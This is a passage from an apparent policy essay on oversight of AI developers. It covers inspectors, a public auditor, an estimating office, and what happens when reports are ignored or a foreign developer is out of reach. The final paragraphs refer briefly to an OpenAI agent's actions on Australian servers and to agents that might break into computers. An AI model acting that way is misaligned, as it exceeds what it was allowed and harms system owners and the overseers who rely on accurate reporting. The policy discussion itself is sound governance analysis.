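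Employees are probably the best protection against deliberate concealment. Several people usually know about a serious incident, and a manager who wants to hide it has to trust all of them to keep quiet. A confidential complaint would have added little in the Medicare case, but it could be decisive when an incident is being concealed, provided the law protects the person who makes it.

### If the authority ignores the reports

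The authority could receive every letter on time and still do nothing, perhaps because it is short of staff or because the President doesn't want to embarrass a favoured company. The design would require the authority to answer each serious report in writing within 14 days. The public auditor would publish the number of late answers and send the reports themselves to congressional committees.

An agency can also say in writing that it has acted on a recommendation when it hasn't. In September 2023, internal auditors at Services Australia found that the agency was not assessing suspected data breaches within the 30 days allowed by law, and recommended a central register of suspected breaches. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency reported the recommendations closed the next month, but Australia's national audit office had not verified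 that the agency had carried them out. The agency may well have done the work, but the example is a good reason for the public auditor to check what happened after a report instead of counting replies.

If both the authority and Congress chose not to act, the design could rely on little except publicity. The President could also dismiss the public auditor. The President would find it harder to remove the inspectors, since they would work for the companies, but they would be reporting to officials who did not want to hear from them.

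### If the developer is out of reach

An American law could impose an inspector on OpenAI, but not on a company in China with no American offices, customers or investors. If such a company lets anyone download its model, people in the United States can use it. Congress could bar American cloud companies from hosting the model, but copies would still circulate.

The estimating office would be the most useful of the three in this case, because it could download the model and test it. The tests might show that the model was good at breaking into computers, but they would not show whether the developer's own agents had already broken into any, or what its staff had done about it.

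Australia was in much the same position with OpenAI. It could investigate its own servers and invite the company to a hearing, but it had no inspector in San Francisco. Altman declined to appear, and much of what Australians know about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI. An agreement with the United States could let Australia ask the American auditor to examine a developer's records on its behalf. This kind of agreement would not help with a developer whose own government refused to take part.
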